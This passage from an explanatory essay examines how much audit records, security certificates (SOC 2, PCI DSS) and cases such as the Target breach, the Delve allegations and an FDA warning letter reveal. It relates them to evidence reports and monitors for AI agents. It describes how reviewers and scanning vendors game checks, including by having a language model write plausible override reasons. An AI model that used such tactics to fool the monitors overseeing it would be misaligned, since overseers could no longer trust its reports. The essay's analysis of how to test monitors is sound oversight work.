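Review times, the information on the screen and the reasons for overrides are worth recording, mainly because they can expose sham reviews. A median review time of two seconds for a ten-page file is nearly conclusive evidence of a sham. If the screen never displayed the customer's history, the reviewer could not have considered it on that screen. An auditor can check a specific reason for an override, such as "the customer returned only one of the two items".

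Good values prove much less. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of company emissions. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on each table, whether they judged it correctly or not. They caught 82% of simple copying errors but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A more detailed analysis found that people who spent longer on the whole task were more accurate, so time is some evidence of accuracy, but a logged review time of a minute is poor evidence that a particular decision was sound.

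Asking for reasons can also change the decisions. Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A company that requires a written reason for overrides but not for approvals makes approval easier, so it may get a similar result. Asking for a reason in a random sample of both approvals and overrides would avoid this.

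Reviewers can game all of these measures. If the minimum time is 30 seconds, they can open a case and check their email until the time is up. If the company expects some overrides, they can reject a few harmless cases. If they have to give a reason, they can have a language model write a plausible one in seconds, and an auditor may be unable to tell that the reviewer never thought about the case.

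The more serious objection is that this is surveillance of staff. Cigna already measured its doctors' speed and sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had handled. A follow-up investigation, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise an expensive treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that they could not do a good job in that time. Cigna could have used the same data to find rushed reviews, but the data put pressure on doctors to work faster.

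A company can reduce this risk by analysing review times for whole teams and keeping them out of individual performance ratings. It would still need to identify individuals when investigating a particular decision, so it should limit who can see those records and for how long. If the typical review takes two seconds, managers should check how many cases they assigned to each reviewer before blaming anyone for carelessness.

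## Whether security certificates reflect actual security

Companies collected evidence of their own security and showed customers certificates based on it long before they had AI agents to log. Customers rely on these certificates because they can't inspect every supplier themselves. Researchers have compared some certificates, and the rules behind them, with the protection they are supposed to represent.

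### SOC 2 and PCI DSS

An American software company that sells to large businesses usually needs a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. An independent accountant examines the controls that protect customers' data and gives a formal opinion on them, called an attestation, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reports that accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations, though people often call a company "SOC 2 compliant".

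In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often three months to a year. Suppose a company's rule is to close a departing employee's account within a day. For Type 1, the accountant checks that the rule makes sense and that the company has a process for carrying it out. For Type 2, the accountant also samples employees who left during the period and compares each departure date with the date the account closed. Type 2 is much stronger evidence. In both types, the company describes its own controls, and the accountant has to judge whether they are adequate for that business.

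The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is more prescriptive. A council founded by Visa, Mastercard and other card companies maintains it for every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Its 12 broad requirements cover matters such as network security, access control and testing.

A shop has to prove its compliance to the bank that handles its card payments. Only the largest businesses, roughly those with over a million card transactions a year, must have an on-site audit. The rest fill in a questionnaire and have a vendor scan their website remotely every quarter. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, went through the most comprehensive questionnaire for shops and found that a scanner could check only 31 of its 340 questions. The bank has to trust the shop's answers to most of the others.

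### Scanning a shop full of flaws

Rahaman and colleagues also ran, in effect, a large seeded test. They built an online shop with 35 security flaws and ordered scans from six vendors. A remote scanner could in principle find 29 of the flaws, and the rules required the shop to fix 26 of those. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the vendor demanded and ordered another, repeating this until the shop passed.

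| Vendor | Approved by the council | Price | Requests sent in the first scan | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 64,033 | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 (same scanning system) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 147,038 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 23,912 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 39,836 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 31,583 | 7 | 25 |

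All six vendors passed the shop while it still had serious flaws. None noticed that it sent login details without encryption, or that an attacker could get past its login pages by typing in database commands.

All six vendors detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which should have meant automatic failure under the council's guidelines. Four of them listed it as a minor point in their scan reports and certified the shop anyway.

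The number of requests was a poor guide to the quality of a scan. The system behind vendors 1 and 4 sent the most requests, but vendor 2 found more flaws with fewer. Price was also a poor guide, since vendor 4 sold the same scans as vendor 1 for a sixth of the price.

To be approved, vendors must pass the council's test on a website with planted flaws. The council told the researchers that it keeps changing this test so that vendors can't game it, but four vendors that had passed it missed many of the flaws in the researchers' shop. A company that buys a monitor for its AI agents should therefore run its own test with planted flaws instead of relying on the vendor's results. Scanning vendors also have a commercial reason to be lenient, like the factory-paid auditors in Gujarat, because a shop that keeps failing may switch to a competitor.

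Rahaman and colleagues then examined 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using their own gentler scanner, which looked for 17 of the flaws. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. A manual check of the results for 100 of the websites revealed only one false alarm.

The researchers assumed that these shops had passed their scans, because banks require it, but did not confirm this. The 86% figure also makes the problem look much bigger than it is. The most common flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had tampered with them, and an attacker would still need to plant a malicious script to exploit it. Adding up the study's figures for the flaws it rates as high severity shows that between 14% and 28% of the shops had at least one, which is still a lot.

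### Following weak rules perfectly

A company can also follow a standard completely and still be insecure, because the standard has gaps. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for such gaps in three American standards: the tax agency's rules for protecting tax data, part of the security standard for the electricity grid, and PCI DSS. They assumed that an organisation followed every rule exactly and did nothing more. A team of six went through the documents line by line and recorded 148 problems, 46 of them in PCI DSS.

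Several of these problems would be familiar to anyone who has to interpret an AI log:

- The tax rules require an inventory of devices, but nobody has to compare it with a list of the devices that should be there. An intruder's computer could end up on the inventory as a legitimate one.
- Under two clauses of PCI DSS, the assessor makes certain checks only if the company has a particular control, such as automated monitoring. A company can avoid failing these checks by not having the control.
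- The grid standard requires companies to keep logs for 90 days, although intruders can remain in a network for years before anyone notices. The AI Act's general minimum of six months is only slightly better in this respect.

Four experts who work with the standards reviewed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 from experience, considered ten plausible and rejected three. The researchers prioritized the most serious problems when choosing the 49, so the experts might have confirmed a different share of the rest.

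The assumption that organisations do nothing beyond the rules is also unrealistic. Two New York City officials rejected one of the problems because the city always encrypts complete tax records, which would protect the details that the rules leave out. *Above and Beyond*, a 2022 follow-up by Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, describes organisations that add their own measures to fill gaps in the rules. The 2020 study therefore shows how a compliant organisation could be insecure, but it does not measure how often this happens.

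Still, all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, which gives some organisations good reason to do only the minimum. A PCI DSS assessor told the researchers that companies often delay repairs and then assign one or two people to them full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. An assessor who visits once a year is therefore likely to see better security than the company has for most of the year.

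Standards can improve when someone reports a gap. PCI DSS had applied only to the part of a network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security elsewhere. After the researchers pointed this out, the group drafting the next version extended the rules to the whole network. The tax agency, however, sent only automatic replies to nine attempts to contact it.

### The Target breach

Auditors certified the American retailer Target under PCI DSS in September 2013. In November, attackers broke into its network and stole the details of 40 million payment cards. Target's security software had raised alerts about the attackers' malware. The company later admitted that its security staff had looked at some of this activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up.

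The certificate may have been accurate in September, since a company's security can get worse in two months. The alerts are more relevant to AI agents. They are good evidence that Target's monitoring worked, and a report that counted them could have presented them as a success. To learn whether staff would act on a real alert, Target would have needed something like an unannounced drill.

### The accusations against Delve

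The evidence in these cases was genuine but covered too little. Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, is instead accused of making evidence up. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it soon reached a $300 million valuation, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claims to work for one of Delve's customers published a post about the company. The post, *Delve* (Deepdelver, 2026), alleges that the start-up wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review of the evidence, and that audit firms then simply signed the reports. It describes forms that Delve had already filled in with ten standard risks, three security incidents and the minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve also allegedly gave each customer a public "trust page" listing security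 measures before the customer had done any work. The writer says their employer never carried out the data recovery exercises listed on its page.

The post followed a leak of customers' audit reports through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. According to a widely repeated allegation, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

Delve denies faking compliance. According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, it attributes the similarities to standard templates. A news summary from Infinity Compliance reports that Delve also says it has never signed an audit report. Delve has described its board-minute templates as "starting points only" and offered customers free new audits. Its chief executive apologises to customers in TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* and says the company "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard". The start-up investor Y Combinator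 has cut ties with Delve. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

Delve's point about templates is reasonable for some parts of a report, since every SOC 2 report refers to the same criteria and accountants use standard wording for their opinions. Templates are a much weaker explanation for identical risk assessments or test results, because a ten-person start-up and a company that handles medical records face different risks. The statement that Delve never signed a report doesn't address the main accusation, that it wrote conclusions for others to sign.

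Deepdelver is not a neutral witness either. Deepdelver admits in the post that their employer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, which gives them a reason to blame Delve. But the admission also makes the account somewhat more credible, because few people would invent such an embarrassing detail about their own company.

According to Deepdelver, Delve also told the customer that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. Companies usually fix their problems before the auditor arrives, so a perfect record isn't necessarily suspicious. But if the auditors would have passed anyone, a pass was worthless as evidence. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on flawed certificates could be liable.

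### What a breach shows about a certificate

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets programs use language models from many companies. Its developer had obtained security certificates through Delve. Soon after the accusations appeared, attackers got password-stealing malware into LiteLLM. The developer then dropped Delve and planned to get new certificates through Delve's competitor Vanta and an independent auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*, a company profile on a jobs website.

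LiteLLM's breach doesn't prove that its certificates were false. Companies with honest certificates also suffer breaches, because a SOC 2 opinion covers specific controls and doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail. Suppose that 4% of companies with honest certificates have a serious breach in a given year, compared with 8% of those with false ones. A breach then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who already saw a 30% chance that the certificate was false should raise that to 46%, which is a good reason to investigate.

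Delve had hundreds of customers. At the same invented rate of 4%, 500 companies with honest certificates would have about 20 serious breaches a year, and journalists could easily connect each one to the scandal. A year without a breach would be even weaker evidence for an honest certificate than a breach would be against one, with a likelihood ratio of only 0.96/0.92, or about 1.04.

An investigator could learn more by comparing LiteLLM's reports with what the company was doing at the time. If a report mentions a penetration test, for example, the tester should be able to confirm that it took place.

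The same caution applies to Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies. *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a post on the blog of compliance vendor Captain Compliance, blames a data breach at Mercor partly on the company's trust in Delve. But the class action it describes, filed on 1 April 2026, accuses Mercor of inadequate security, and Delve does not appear to be a defendant.

### Comparing reports from the same firm

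American accountants were worried about quick SOC 2 reports before the Delve accusations. In a February 2026 Journal of Accountancy article on "fast and easy" reports, several complained that software vendors promised results within weeks or even hours and sent customers to small accounting firms that signed huge numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said you could compare any five of these reports and find them "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

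The AICPA has since turned this comparison into guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the institute is concerned that some firms rely too heavily on outside SOC platforms without using their own professional judgment. In a May 2026 alert, it warned that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. It advised reviewers to ask how the firm uses such platforms, whether its timelines are realistic, and whether it adapts each examination to the client.

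If the answers suggest a higher risk, the reviewer may select several examinations, often about five, led by different partners. The reviewer then compares the reports with each other and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests are a warning sign. If they show that the firm did not follow professional standards, the reviewer will probably class the work as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its quality management or pay for an outside review. The AICPA also planned, from 1 June, to contact the leaders of these peer reviews early in the process.

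Five reports are enough to catch a firm that copies nearly everything. If 90% of a firm's reports are copies of one template, a random sample of five will almost certainly include at least two copies, but the chance falls to about 26% if only 20% are copies. Reviewers who suspect occasional copying therefore need a larger sample or a way to pick out suspicious reports, such as those the firm finished unusually fast.

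Language models will probably make this check less useful, since they can easily reword a template for every client. Five differently worded reports are therefore weak evidence that an accountant did five separate examinations. Reviewers can also check a report's details against records. If a report mentions a sample of 25 former employees, the accountant should have the list, and the client's payroll should confirm that those people left.

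### A drug maker's AI-written documents

Accountants at least have a professional tradition of asking whether the work behind a document was done. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, apparently used AI agents to produce documents that it did not check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected its factory in October 2025 and sent it a warning letter on 2 April 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter as the first in which the FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to meet manufacturing rules.

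According to the FDA's letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company told inspectors it had used AI agents to create product specifications, procedures and master production records (the instructions for making each product). The FDA held that the company had broken the rules by failing to review these documents for accuracy and compliance.

The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold its drugs without validating its production process, that is, without showing that the process reliably produces what it should. The company replied that it did not know about this legal requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. A reviewer who checked each AI-written document for errors might have missed this too, because the problem was a missing step. The Agent Forensics table for Article 14 similarly leaves out automation bias. In both cases, the reader needs to know the law well enough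 to notice the omission.

Many of Purolea's problems had little to do with AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. The letter includes no finding on whether the AI-written documents contained mistakes, so it is not evidence of how reliable such documents are. The insects and filth show why inspectors visit factories, since even a flawless cleaning procedure would not have been evidence that the building was clean.

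The FDA still allows Purolea to use AI for procedures and specifications if it resumes production, provided that an authorised person in its quality unit reviews and clears the output. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not think the letter meant that the agency opposes AI. But the review requirement will help only if the reviewer understands the rules. Someone who had never heard of process validation would probably have approved the same incomplete set of documents.

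### What certification can improve

Certification can still be useful. Rahaman and colleagues' experiment contains good evidence for this, although they present it mainly as a failure. The shop had 29 detectable flaws before the first scan, and the researchers had to fix all but seven to pass vendor 2's scan. Even the weakest vendor made them fix three, including a database that anyone could open without a password. A real shop would probably start with far fewer flaws and so improve less, but an owner with no security expertise would still benefit from being told to set a password.

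The scans worked best when the vendor told the shop exactly what was wrong and withheld the certificate until someone fixed it. The State Department's risk scores probably led to repairs for similar reasons. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, argues that companies that care about security treat the findings of accountants' examinations as a chance to improve their controls. This is plausible, but Linton's firm sells such examinations.

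There is little direct evidence that certified companies suffer fewer breaches. Such evidence would also be hard to interpret, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, while companies with valuable data may both need certificates and attract more attackers. A fair comparison would have to follow similar companies, only some of which became certified.

Certification also takes time that a company could spend on other security work. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues assigned 10% of its staff to compliance. In New York City, the compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for a single audit by the tax agency. Some of that work may have improved security, but Stevens and colleagues didn't measure how much.

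Accountants who perform SOC examinations have good reason to use automation. They told the Journal of Accountancy that the new tools make the process quicker and more efficient. Clients used to send dozens of screenshots or spreadsheets, but a tool can pull the data directly from their systems into one place. Data collected this way is also harder to alter than a screenshot. The accountants mainly object to vendors who use speed as a selling point and pressure firms to do less checking. An accountant who saves two days on collecting files could use them to decide which controls need a closer look.

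### False evidence and uninformative evidence

Evidence can be fabricated, like minutes of a board meeting that never took place. It can also be accurate but uninformative, because it would look much the same if the company's security were poor. The shop in Rahaman and colleagues' experiment had passed its scans, but its certificates were poor evidence that attackers could not get in through its login pages, because none of the scanners had detected the flaws there.

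Fabricated records and ineffective scans need different remedies, and tamper-evident storage solves neither problem. An auditor can expose fabricated minutes by asking the people who supposedly attended, or by comparing the minutes with their calendars. Similar checks on a genuine scan would only confirm that it took place. To find out whether the scan was effective, the auditor needs a seeded test, which plants known flaws and checks whether the scan finds them.

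Reports on AI agents can have both problems, but the AICPA's warning sign should be applied to them with care. Printing the same sentence about Article 14 at the end of every report is not fraud, because the sentence is openly a template. An auditor could still compare reports from several companies and ignore the statements that never change.

Purolea, the manufacturer in the FDA's letter, had relied on its suppliers' certificates of analysis, which give the results of tests on an ingredient. American drug rules let manufacturers rely on these certificates for some tests, but require them to check the ingredient's identity themselves and verify the supplier's results at appropriate intervals. A company that deploys an AI agent could sensibly treat the vendor's evidence report the same way, accepting the vendor's figures for most months, comparing them with its own payment records a few times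 a year, and always running its own test of the stop button.

Automated evidence reports on AI agents do not yet have some of the safeguards that surround certification. An accountant who signs a false SOC 2 opinion can lose a licence, and peer reviewers can inspect the files behind it. An automated report often has no signatory, so it may be unclear who should answer for a mistake. Payment-card scanners can also draw on long public lists of known software flaws, so testers can measure what share of those flaws a scanner misses. Developers are still learning how AI agents fail, and nobody can yet write a complete list of the faults an agent's monitor should catch.
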